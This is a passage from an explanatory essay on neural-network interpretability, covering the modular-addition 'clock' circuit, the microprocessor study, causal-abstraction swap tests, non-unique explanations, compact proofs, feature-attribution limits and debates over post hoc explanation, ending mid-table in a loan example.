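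A description of the circuit identifies its parts and what they contribute. The network first uses a table to convert each input into a list of 128 numbers. Nanda and colleagues noticed that the entries in this table rise and fall in regular waves as the input goes from 0 to 112. Later parts of the network make significant use of only five frequencies, those with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 full waves over that range. Two attention heads multiply waves from one input by waves from the other, while the remaining two mainly make the waves stronger. Of the 512 units, 433 closely follow a combination of waves of a single frequency. The output weights use just ten quantities from all these units, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

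The algorithm explains what the waves are for. Each number from 0 to 112 corresponds to an angle, as each hour on a clock face does, and adding two numbers means turning through one angle and then the other. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network turns the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
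sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c by turning back through the angle for c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. This happens when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or 113.

The same method works by hand with a clock of five hours. Let a = 3 and b = 4, so that the right answer is 7 − 5 = 2. At frequency 1, each hour is 72 degrees, which puts a at 216 degrees and b at 288 degrees. The cosines are −0.809 and 0.309, and the sines are −0.588 and −0.951. The first two identities give

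cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809
sin(w(a + b)) = (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, or two hours. The table below gives the scores for the five possible answers at this frequency and at frequency 2, where each hour is 144 degrees.

| Possible answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
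| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **2** |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

Either frequency alone picks the right answer, but using both makes the gap between the right answer and the next best much wider. On the clock with 113 hours, a single frequency gives a very small gap. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five of the network's frequencies counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

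The highest-level description is that the network outputs a + b modulo 113. Marr would also want the reason, which is that the researchers chose training examples that follow this rule. Someone taking Dennett's intentional stance would make the same predictions by assuming that the network has the goal of giving the right sum and knows how to add.

### What each step up gains and loses

Moving up from the weights makes the network possible to think about. A person who knows the algorithm and the five frequencies can answer what-if questions without running the network. They would expect it to get worse without frequency 14 and not to miss frequency 15, and this is how it behaved when Nanda and colleagues removed single frequencies from its scores. Removing everything the output weights read from the units except the ten sines and cosines halved its loss, while removing those ten made it worse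 than random guessing. (How far such tests show that a simplified description is true of a network is a question of its own.)

The algorithmic description mostly leaves out the network's error. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the actual scores with this sum, the loss on unseen pairs fell by about 80%. The algorithm therefore describes a slightly better adder than the one they trained. This is an advantage for most purposes, but finding out which sums the network comes closest to getting wrong requires going back to the weights.

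The algorithm also applies to more networks than the circuit does. Nanda and colleagues trained four more copies from different random starting weights, and each ended up with a different set of three or four key frequencies. A list of which units handle frequency 14 would be useless for a copy that doesn't use that frequency, but all five networks add by rotation. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises work by Zhong and colleagues, who named the rotation method the "clock" and found that some networks learn another method, which they called the "pizza". Some networks run several methods in parallel. Only the one-line description of the task covers all of these networks, and it also covers a pocket calculator.

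The one-line description of the task doesn't explain how the network gets its answers, and the network's training history shows why this can matter. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorising its training examples. For about 8,000 more passes, it got every training pair right but did badly on the other pairs, and its outputs barely changed. During that time, the description "It adds modulo 113" fitted the training pairs perfectly but was false of the network. Dennett pointed out this weakness in the intentional stance, which fails when a system has a flaw that the predictor assumed it didn't have. Meanwhile, the rotation circuit was slowly forming. Nanda and colleagues could see this because knowing the algorithm let them measure how well the network would do with only its five final frequencies, and that performance was already improving.

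Researchers can also describe two levels well without explaining how they connect. Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that they showed *that* the 512 units produce the required sines and cosines of a + b without explaining *how*, and so left this part of the network a black box. These units add up their inputs and set negative results to zero, which does not obviously multiply one wave by another. Zhong and colleagues had handled a similar network by going through every possible input, but *Modular addition without black-boxes* points out that a full list of inputs and outputs is no shorter than the thing it describes. Like Ben's spreadsheet of loan decisions, such a list records what the units do without explaining why.

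### Complete data about a chip

Nanda and colleagues worked upwards from the weights. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether analysing complete data about a system's lowest level is always enough to reveal the others. They chose a system that engineers already understand at every level, the MOS 6502 processor. It was used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's early games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections, accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and studied it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

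One such method is to destroy a part and see what the animal can no longer do. In the simulation, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay switched on, then checked whether each game got as far as drawing its first picture. This stopped every game for 1,560 transistors, two games for 200, exactly one game for 186, and no games for 1,565. (The published figures add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The 186 transistors are not specific to one game, because each transistor is part of something simple and general, such as a circuit that adds two binary digits. A neuroscientist who found 186 such cells in a brain might still conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

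The other methods did little better:

- The complete wiring diagram let an algorithm sort transistors into "types", although the chip has only one physical type of transistor.
- A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that the study displays had any direct role in setting brightness.
- A statistical test of which regions influence which others found some real connections and missed an obvious one.
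- A method that boils the activity of all the transistors down to six patterns picked out the chip's clock and its signal for switching between reading and writing. Jonas and Kording knew what these signals meant only because they already knew the chip.

Students of electrical engineering learn a quite different description of the processor. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. If the instruction is an addition, the arithmetic unit adds the contents of two registers, which are small stores for numbers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy, even though the simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second with no measurement error.

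Jonas and Kording conclude that a neuroscientist could not understand a microprocessor with current methods, but they do not rule out that one eventually could. They suggest that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. The second suggestion is close to Marr's view that a mechanism is easier to understand once one understands the problem it solves.

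Nanda and colleagues also relied on removing things from their network, and it worked. The network did only one task, the condition Jonas and Kording had wished for. They also removed frequencies, which they had reason to think were the working parts of an algorithm, rather than whichever components were easiest to switch off. If they had only disabled the 512 units one by one, they would presumably have learned little beyond which units matter for addition. The two systems are so different that it is hard to tell which advantage mattered more.

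### Choosing a level, a vocabulary and a precision

For Dennett, adopting a stance is a practical decision and is not intrinsically right or wrong. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) appear to take the opposite view in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. They complain that researchers tend to start with a favourite kind of object, such as the single unit or the circuit, and then assume that a behaviour is organised at that level because their method found something there. They want researchers to treat the choice of object as a hypothesis and test it against the neighbouring levels. For example, someone who finds a unit that responds only to faces should check whether the rest of the population can still tell faces apart without it, and someone who finds a population-wide pattern should check whether a few units are enough to produce the behaviour.

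Neither the single unit nor the population of units is the right level of description in general. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still tell which task an animal was doing from the activity of many neurons after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to the task. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity has sometimes been a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on that unit. Yet other researchers have found single units that represent recognisable things and change the network's behaviour when manipulated.

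The disagreement with Dennett is smaller than it looks. People choose which question to ask for practical reasons, and a repairman and an opponent have good reasons to ask different ones. But whether a network has an orderly description at the level the question calls for is a fact about the network, and people can be wrong about it.

Hu and colleagues also propose looking for what stays the same when conditions change, and moving to a different level if the first one captures only the details of a single case. They cite findings that the algorithm behind a behaviour can persist through training and across model sizes while different components carry it out. The adding network fits this pattern, since its frequencies vary with the random start but the rotation does not. But stability alone is not enough to choose a level. If the comparison includes networks that use the pizza method, only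 the task stays the same. In any wide enough comparison, the task will be the most stable level, although it explains the least. A researcher therefore has to decide first how wide a range of networks the explanation should cover.

Even at the right level, a network can look unintelligible if it is described in the wrong terms. After the success with addition, researchers looked for the same kind of waves in networks that multiply modulo a prime number. They found a jumble of all frequencies, which suggested that multiplication needs a different and less intelligible algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the jumble to the method of analysis. Multiplication turns into addition if each nonzero number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 5, for instance, the powers of 2 cycle through 1, 2, 4, 3. To multiply 3 by 4, write them as 2³ and 2² and add the exponents to get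 2⁵. Since the cycle has four steps, 2⁵ is the same as 2¹, so the answer is 2, which is also the remainder when 12 is divided by 5. When the paper analysed a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 in terms of these exponents, a few clean frequencies appeared, showing that the network was adding exponents on a clock. Its weights were as orderly as those of the adding network, so we should be slower to call a network unintelligible just because one way of describing it has failed.

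Descriptions of a model also differ in precision. *Dmitry's Koan*, a January 2025 post named after an objection Dmitry Vaintrob often raises at conferences, argues that "there is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." The post illustrates this with two extremes. At one extreme, a table of which words tend to follow which, in sequences of three or four, accounts for most of the improvement in loss between an untrained language model and a very large trained one. Nobody would accept that table as an explanation of the large model, since most of the model's quality comes from the small remaining improvement. At the other extreme, an exact interpretation would have to explain all the random noise that the network picked up in training.

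There is no obvious place to stop in between. One could aim to explain everything that improves the network's performance, but a network can slightly improve its training loss by memorising a single example. Explaining only what helps on new examples doesn't fully solve the problem. If a few dozen websites repeat the same line of obscure fan fiction, a part of the network that has memorised it will help on new text as well. Vaintrob therefore suggests choosing a level of precision explicitly, for example by stating how much of the loss an explanation should account for. Another suggestion is to repeat an experiment on a degraded version of the network, such as a copy saved earlier in training, to see how well the network must perform before the phenomenon appears.

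Nanda and colleagues made such a choice, although they did not describe it this way. Their network has a connection that carries information around the 512 units. Cutting it nearly quadruples the loss, but the loss starts so small that every answer stays the same, so they left the connection out of their explanation. That is reasonable for explaining how the network adds, but it would be a mistake for explaining the network's exact scores. Precision is therefore a separate choice from level, since two people can both describe the algorithm and still disagree about whether to include that connection.

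### Explaining the training instead

A more radical option is to explain how a network is produced rather than describe the finished network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Engineers understand this code and teach it to students, but nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt that they grasped how the trained network worked. They argue that, at least for now, people understand networks best through the architecture, loss function and learning rule that produce them. Knowing these is also far more useful for building a different network than having another network's weights.

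Lillicrap and Kording expect the weights to resist a short description because most of the information in them comes from the world. No general principle would let anyone work out, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, despite its 255,168 possible games, but nobody has found anything comparable for Go. Lillicrap and Kording are also wary of a popular analogy with gases, which Marr had used as well. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual atoms because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose all trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces that go back to birth. The adding network doesn't contradict this, since its whole subject matter fits into one line. Lillicrap and Kording do not claim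 to have shown that a compact description is impossible, and they allow that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful about the comparison with physics, mainly because they apply it to training. Researchers can already observe every step of training, so the obstacle is complexity, which physicists have often handled by predicting coarse quantities instead of following every particle. Simon and colleagues see the beginnings of a similar theory, which they call "learning mechanics". Their evidence includes simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, and scaling laws, which predict how a network's performance improves as its size, data and computing power grow. They do not want the theory to describe everything, because a complete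 description would be as complex as the thing it described. They expect its relationship to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what particular networks compute internally, to be roughly like that of physics to biology.

A theory like this could explain why larger networks make fewer errors, or why one learning rate works and another doesn't. It would explain little about a single output, such as the adding network's answer of 37 to 100 + 50. The fact that gradient descent adjusted the network's weights to reduce its errors explains little about that answer, because it is equally true of the four other copies, which reached their answers through different frequencies. It was also true 5,000 passes into training, when the network still got most unfamiliar pairs wrong. Knowing the training data helps more. Someone who knew that most of the wolf photographs had snow in them could have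 guessed what the husky classifier would learn, but would still have had to examine the classifier to find out whether snow had decided a particular case.

The finished weights cannot show why the adding network learned to rotate when it had already memorised its examples. Nanda and colleagues found the likely reason in *weight decay*, a part of the training procedure that constantly pushes all the weights towards zero. Rotation gets the sums right with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never progressed from memorising to adding. This explains the training, but they could not have found it by studying the training procedure alone, because they had to know which five frequencies to measure to follow the shift from memorising to rotation.

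## When a simplified description is true of the model

A description can predict everything a model outputs and still be wrong about how the model works. For example, two programs might both add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. One keeps a running total, so for n = 4 it goes through 1, 3, 6 and 10. The other multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result, so for n = 4 it computes (4 × 5) / 2 = 10. The programs give the same output for every n, so someone who thought the first program used the formula would always predict its output correctly while it ran normally. But if a fault changed the running total from 6 to 5, the program would output 9, and they couldn't predict that from the formula because it has no running total.

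*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses two terms for this difference. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* to the extent that its outputs match the model's, and *explanatory faithfulness* to the extent that its steps match the model's internal steps. The exact definition of explanatory faithfulness compares the explanation's intermediate values with the model's activations, layer by layer, over a stated range of inputs.

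The definition is hard to apply directly, mainly because someone must first specify which of the model's activations represent each variable in the explanation. A useful explanation has far fewer intermediate values than the model. For example, it might have two yes-or-no variables where the model has 512 activations, and these can't be compared without that mapping.

### Swapping activations between inputs

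The usual test of whether an explanation is faithful to a model comes from a theory called *causal abstraction*. Researchers propose a simple algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and then make corresponding changes to both. If the algorithm is a true description of the network, the network's output should change in the same way as the algorithm's.

The toy network with eleven trained numbers, which computes "if x then y else z", is small enough to test by hand. Its last step turns the values of the two middle units into the output:

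output = sigmoid(−4.42h₁ + 6.64h₂ + 4.95)

Suppose someone proposes that the network computes two variables, A ("x and y are both 1") and B ("x is 0 and z is 1"), and outputs 1 if at least one is true. They match A to h₂, counting A as true when h₂ is above 2, and B to h₁, counting B as true when h₁ is below 1. Someone else proposes the same variables but thinks the network outputs 1 if *exactly one* is true. Since x cannot be both 0 and 1, A and B are never both true. The two algorithms therefore agree on all eight inputs, and no test that only compares inputs with outputs can distinguish them.

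A swap can test whether each algorithm describes the network. We first run the network on a *base* input (0, 0, 1) and a *source* input (1, 1, 0). Then we run the base input again, but overwrite h₂ with its value from the source input. Finally, we run each algorithm on the base input, giving A its value from the source input without overwriting B.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Network's output | A | B | "A or B" | "Exactly one" |
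|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.993 | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Source: 1, 1, 0 | 5.21 | 3.79 | 0.999 | yes | no | 1 | 1 |
| Base with h₂ from the source | 0 | 3.79 | 1.000 | yes | yes | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the network computes sigmoid(−4.42 × 0 + 6.64 × 3.79 + 4.95) = sigmoid(30.1), which is practically 1, as "A or B" predicted and "exactly one" did not. "A or B" also correctly predicts the result of every other swap of h₁ or h₂ between two of the eight inputs. The share of swaps that an algorithm predicts correctly is its *interchange intervention accuracy*, which is 100% for "A or B".

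In larger networks, a variable rarely has a dedicated unit, so researchers use an *alignment map*, a reversible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates. They overwrite the coordinates that represent the variable, convert back to ordinary activations and run the rest of the network. A method by Geiger and colleagues uses gradient descent to search for a map for which these swaps produce the outputs that the simplified description predicts. The method allows only linear maps, in effect rotations of the coordinates, so it assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions in its activations.

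### Different algorithms for the same sums

People can know exactly what task a network performs and still be wrong about its algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the rotation method, called the Clock. Others had fixed attention, which could not multiply one input by another. These networks also placed the numbers around a circle but added them by a different method.

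The Pizza method averages the two points that represent the numbers being added. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies towards 2 o'clock. The numbers 6 and 10 also add up to 4, since 16 is 4 past 12, and their midpoint lies towards 8 o'clock, directly opposite 2. All pairs with this sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and each other sum has its own line. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on or close to, which is like finding the right pair of opposite pizza slices.

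The method has a weak spot. The numbers 5 and 11 sit opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, as it is for every opposite pair, and the sum is lost. This shows up in the formula for the score of each possible answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

With w = 30 degrees, the extra factor is 0.87 for the pair 1 and 3, and 0 for the pair 5 and 11. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the methods apart by checking whether a network's score for the right answer depends on the distance between the two inputs. (A network can still get nearly all its sums right with the Pizza by using several circles, because a pair that is opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.)

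When "The Clock and the Pizza" isolated each of the three main circles in a Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula accounted for about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula could have mistaken it for a decent explanation with some noise left over, though it describes an algorithm the network did not use. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for an explanation until someone has tested a serious alternative.

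Whether the two methods count as different algorithms again depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several partial clues. If that is right, it is true of both networks that they combine partial clues, and of only one that it also adds angles.

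### Too many explanations that pass

Zhong and colleagues studied different networks, and better tests showed which method each one used. A more worrying case would be a single network for which incompatible explanations all pass the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two middle layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

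Méloux and colleagues searched for interpretations of the network in the two ways researchers commonly use. The first starts from a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs by itself, and assigns each unit a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fits its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The second way starts from an algorithm and looks for units that pass the swap test. They tried only two algorithms for XOR on this network, and both passed perfectly, fitting the network in 159 ways between them.

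Larger networks made the problem worse. As the middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer spare units, but only up to about four operations.

Some of these explanations are compatible. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network with spare units may run it in both places, and a complete explanation would then include both. The circuit test is also lenient, since a circuit passes if the outputs are right after everything else has been removed. Under a stricter standard, which they discuss, an explanation would have to cover the whole network and justify any omission. But two different algorithms that both pass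 every swap remain a problem. No one can be sure how much of the problem extends to large models, where such a search is impossible. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The problem gets much worse if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that every algorithm for a task then passes the swap test on every network that solves the task. The proof needs some further assumptions, none of them far-fetched. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input, that each layer can still lead to any output, and that the network has enough units for the algorithm's variables.

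A flexible enough map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can do the computing that researchers then credit to the network. If every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, the map can identify the input from the pattern and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map can produce whatever activations make the later layers give the predicted answer.

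This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should continue with "Juana". They proposed an algorithm that first works out the order in which the names appear. With flexible maps, it passed essentially every swap on language models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing and could not do the task, so the algorithm was worthless as an explanation of how they worked, despite its high score.

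Restricting the map to linear functions helps. On a language model with 410 million weights, the linear maps' scores rose during training roughly as the model got better at the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is good evidence that they store some of it non-linearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may perform a little of the task themselves. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without an assumption about how networks store information, there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

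Their results suggest two useful checks. In a further experiment, they tested a flexible map on names they had not used to fit it, and it did badly. Researchers should therefore test an explanation on new names, because one that holds only for the names used to find it describes only those names. They should also repeat the whole search on an untrained copy of the network. If the algorithm fits the copy equally well, the fit is weak evidence of what the trained network learned.

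### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, address the easier problem of whether two networks work in the same way, without saying what that way is. They alter parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, to produce variants that should share its explanation. Then they measure how closely one network's activations match those of its own variants and those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. If the other network matches about as well as the variants do, the two networks probably work in the same way. The score runs from 0, when the variants always match more closely, to 1, when the other network can't be distinguished from the variants.

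They first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they already knew. They wrote six algorithms by hand for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 once, and built 100 transformers for each. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count its entries. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01, so the score seems to reflect how different the algorithms are and not just whether they differ.

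For real language models, the task was again to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Earlier circuit studies had found that the GPT-2 models share one method and the Pythia models another. The average score was 0.13 between models from different families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Since the largest Pythia model tested matched a much smaller one, an explanation of the smaller model might also apply to the larger one.

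This method doesn't solve the problem of uniqueness, though. Sun and Toneva need to know which parts of a network are irrelevant before they can alter them, and for the language models they took this information from earlier circuit studies of the kind that Méloux and colleagues criticise. They also compare activations only up to linear transformations, which brings back the assumption that Sutter and colleagues worry about. Still, researchers can use the method to check a claim that two models work alike without relying on a separate, possibly mistaken explanation of each.

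### Whether there has to be one true explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each network has a single ideal explanation, stated in terms of the structures it has learned, and that researchers are trying to find it. To defend the idea that such explanations describe something real, they use a version of the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. This argument is weaker when success is common. When tens of thousands of interpretations of a network with six middle units all succeed, the success of any one of them is little evidence that it is true.

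At the other extreme, one could accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, without requiring it to be unique. Méloux and colleagues consider this a respectable option. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

I think most of the dispute goes away once we specify which predictions we want an explanation to make. "A or B" and "exactly one" predicted the toy network's outputs equally well, so a person who only wanted outputs could have used either. They stopped being equally good when somebody changed h₂. Two explanations that have passed the same tests so far may give different predictions under a change nobody has tried, and then it matters a lot which one an engineer relied on. It is therefore sensible to look for an intervention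 for which the two surviving explanations predict different results. If none exists, the choice between them has no consequences for anything the network could do. But researchers will seldom know that, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still lists the relation between interpretation and truth among the field's open problems.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

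Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ask what an explanation allows someone to prove about the model, and in how many steps. Their paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, uses no alignment maps.

The networks were small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. If the list has four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. One way to prove how accurate the network is is to run it on all of them, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works.

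Someone who understands the network can write a much shorter proof. Roughly, the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof can check that the larger number in each of the 4,096 pairs gets more attention, then show that whatever else the network does is too weak to change the result. This proof usually guarantees less, however. It might establish that the network is right at least 80% of the time when the true figure is over 99%, because it has to use worst-case bounds for everything the explanation leaves out.

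Two measures of an explanation are the length of the proof it makes possible and the *tightness* of the bound, meaning how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the actual accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 networks with different random starting weights. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it led to tighter bounds.

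The advantage of this method is that if the network does not work as the explanation describes, the proof steps that rely on the explanation will fail or yield a useless bound. A complicated alignment map wouldn't help, because everything in it would lengthen the proof. But the method has a serious practical weakness, because trained weights contain many small errors with no apparent pattern. A short proof has to allow for the worst case of each error, and these allowances add up from step to step until little of the guarantee remains, even though the errors mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues identify this as a main obstacle to proofs for larger models. Two different explanations could also support equally short and tight proofs, so the method ranks explanations but doesn't guarantee a single best one.

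### What scores for input features can establish

Many popular post hoc explanations score the features of an input by how much each contributed to the output. They are not meant to describe the steps inside the network, so it would be unfair to criticize them for lacking explanatory faithfulness. But people should at least be able to learn about the model's behaviour from them.

Feature attribution methods score each input feature by its contribution to a model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that, for a large class of these methods, the scores can be no better than random guessing for questions like whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. The result applies to any reasonably flexible kind of model, including neural networks, and covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A method is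 complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two common methods, have both properties.

One feature is enough to see why. Compare two models of a feature u:

f(u) = u
g(u) = 3u − 2u²

Suppose the baseline is u = 0, where f and g both output 0, and the actual input is u = 1, where both output 1. Completeness requires a score of 1 for u in both cases. But if u rises to 1.1, f's output rises to 1.1, while g's falls to 0.88. Someone who took the score to mean that increasing u would increase the output would be right about f and wrong about g, and couldn't tell from the score which model they had.

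The theorem means that a user can't rely on the scores without knowing more about the model. It does not mean that the scores always mislead, and it doesn't apply to methods without these two properties. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on suitably changed inputs. In the example, a single run at u = 1.1 answers the question.

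### The charge of rationalisation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, makes a broader argument against post hoc explanations. Rudin argues that such an explanation cannot agree with the original model everywhere, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and a user may not know which. For decisions about bail, credit or medical treatment, Rudin recommends models that are simple by design, which she says are often about as accurate as black boxes.

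One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple formula that gave weight to race, and concluded that the scores depended on race even among people of the same age and criminal record. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to depend nonlinearly on age. A formula that treats the effect of age as linear will leave part of that effect unexplained, and can wrongly attribute that part to race if racial groups differ in age.

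Fleisher calls the general worry the *rationalisation objection*, since a rationalisation is a plausible reason that was not the real one. The objection is that a post hoc explanation does a different computation from the original model and sometimes gives a different output, and that an explanation with these faults probably gives no significant understanding. Fleisher accepts that explanations such as LIME's have both faults, but denies that the conclusion follows, because scientific models have them too and still give understanding.

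The ideal gas law, for example, treats the molecules of a gas as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. Physicists know that both assumptions are false. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the law gives a pressure only about 0.4% higher than the more realistic van der Waals equation does. In a half-litre container, the pressure it gives is about 25% higher. Students who learn the law, including when not to use it, come to understand something about gases.

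Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods *idealisations*, and Fleisher lists three ways they help understanding. They make a model simple enough to think with. They mark some factors as unimportant, as the gas law does by setting the attraction between molecules to zero. They can also remove factors that *are* important to make one pattern easier to see. For example, to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, biologists used a model with an infinite population that reproduces without sex. Both assumptions are false of real bats, but the model shows how sharing can benefit a bat in the long run if others share in return. Fleisher thinks LIME's explanations do all three. They replace a huge network with a weighted sum, grey out the parts of a picture that hardly affected the result, and leave out large changes to the input to make the effect of small ones easier to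 see.

This is a good answer to the claim that a false explanation can't give understanding. It doesn't show that any particular explanation does give understanding, and Fleisher doesn't say that it does. The three benefits are not enough, because plain mistakes can also make a model simpler. The model must also be well supported in the ordinary scientific way, for instance by predicting well. Fleisher admits that many current explanations may not meet this standard, since LIME and SHAP can rank different features as most important for the same output, and some methods are easy to fool on purpose.

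The cases above suggest that the reply needs three conditions. People must know roughly where the explanation stops agreeing with the model, as they do with the ideal gas law at high pressure. The explanation must correctly describe how the output changes when the inputs change, since Fleisher's account of understanding requires information about causes, and the scores for f and g show how a method can fail at this. And the conclusion people draw must not depend on the part of the explanation that is false. If Rudin is right, the explanation of COMPAS failed this last condition because it treated the effect of age as a straight line, which would have been a harmless idealisation for estimating average scores but made the explanation unreliable for deciding whether race mattered.

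Scientists often can't check such conditions directly, because they can study the climate or bat evolution only through their models. People who explain a neural network are better off, since they can run the network itself as often as they like. This makes Fleisher's defence more promising than the comparison with science suggests, but it also gives people less excuse for leaving an explanation unchecked. It doesn't weaken Rudin's advice to use a simple model where one is just as accurate, and Fleisher agrees that people then have strong reason to do so. The two still disagree about cases where only a large network does the job well.

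Mechanistic explanations must meet the same conditions. The rotation account of the adding network is also an idealisation, but Nanda and colleagues checked that the connection it leaves out does not change any of the network's answers.

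## How an explanation depends on who asks and why

An explanation answers a question, and two people can use the same words to ask different questions. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen built a theory of explanation on this observation in *The Scientific Image* (1980). In his theory, a why-question consists of a fact, a *contrast class* of alternatives that did not happen, and a relation that fixes what sort of answer is relevant. The person asking usually states only the fact, and the context supplies the rest. For example, someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it or that the tissues need oxygen.

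### Why this rather than that

A refused loan shows how much the contrast matters. Suppose the bank from the earlier example replaces its formula with a small network. The inputs are monthly income and total debt, both in thousands of dollars, the number of late payments in the past year, and the number of completed years at the current address. The network computes

h₁ = relu(debt − 2 × income)
h₂ = relu(4 × late payments − years at address)
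risk = 20 + 5h₁ + 10h₂

and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 50. Ewa earns $4,000 a month, owes $10,000, has paid late once and moved in a year ago. Three other applicants each differ from her in one respect.

| Applicant | Difference from Ewa | h₁ | h₂ | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
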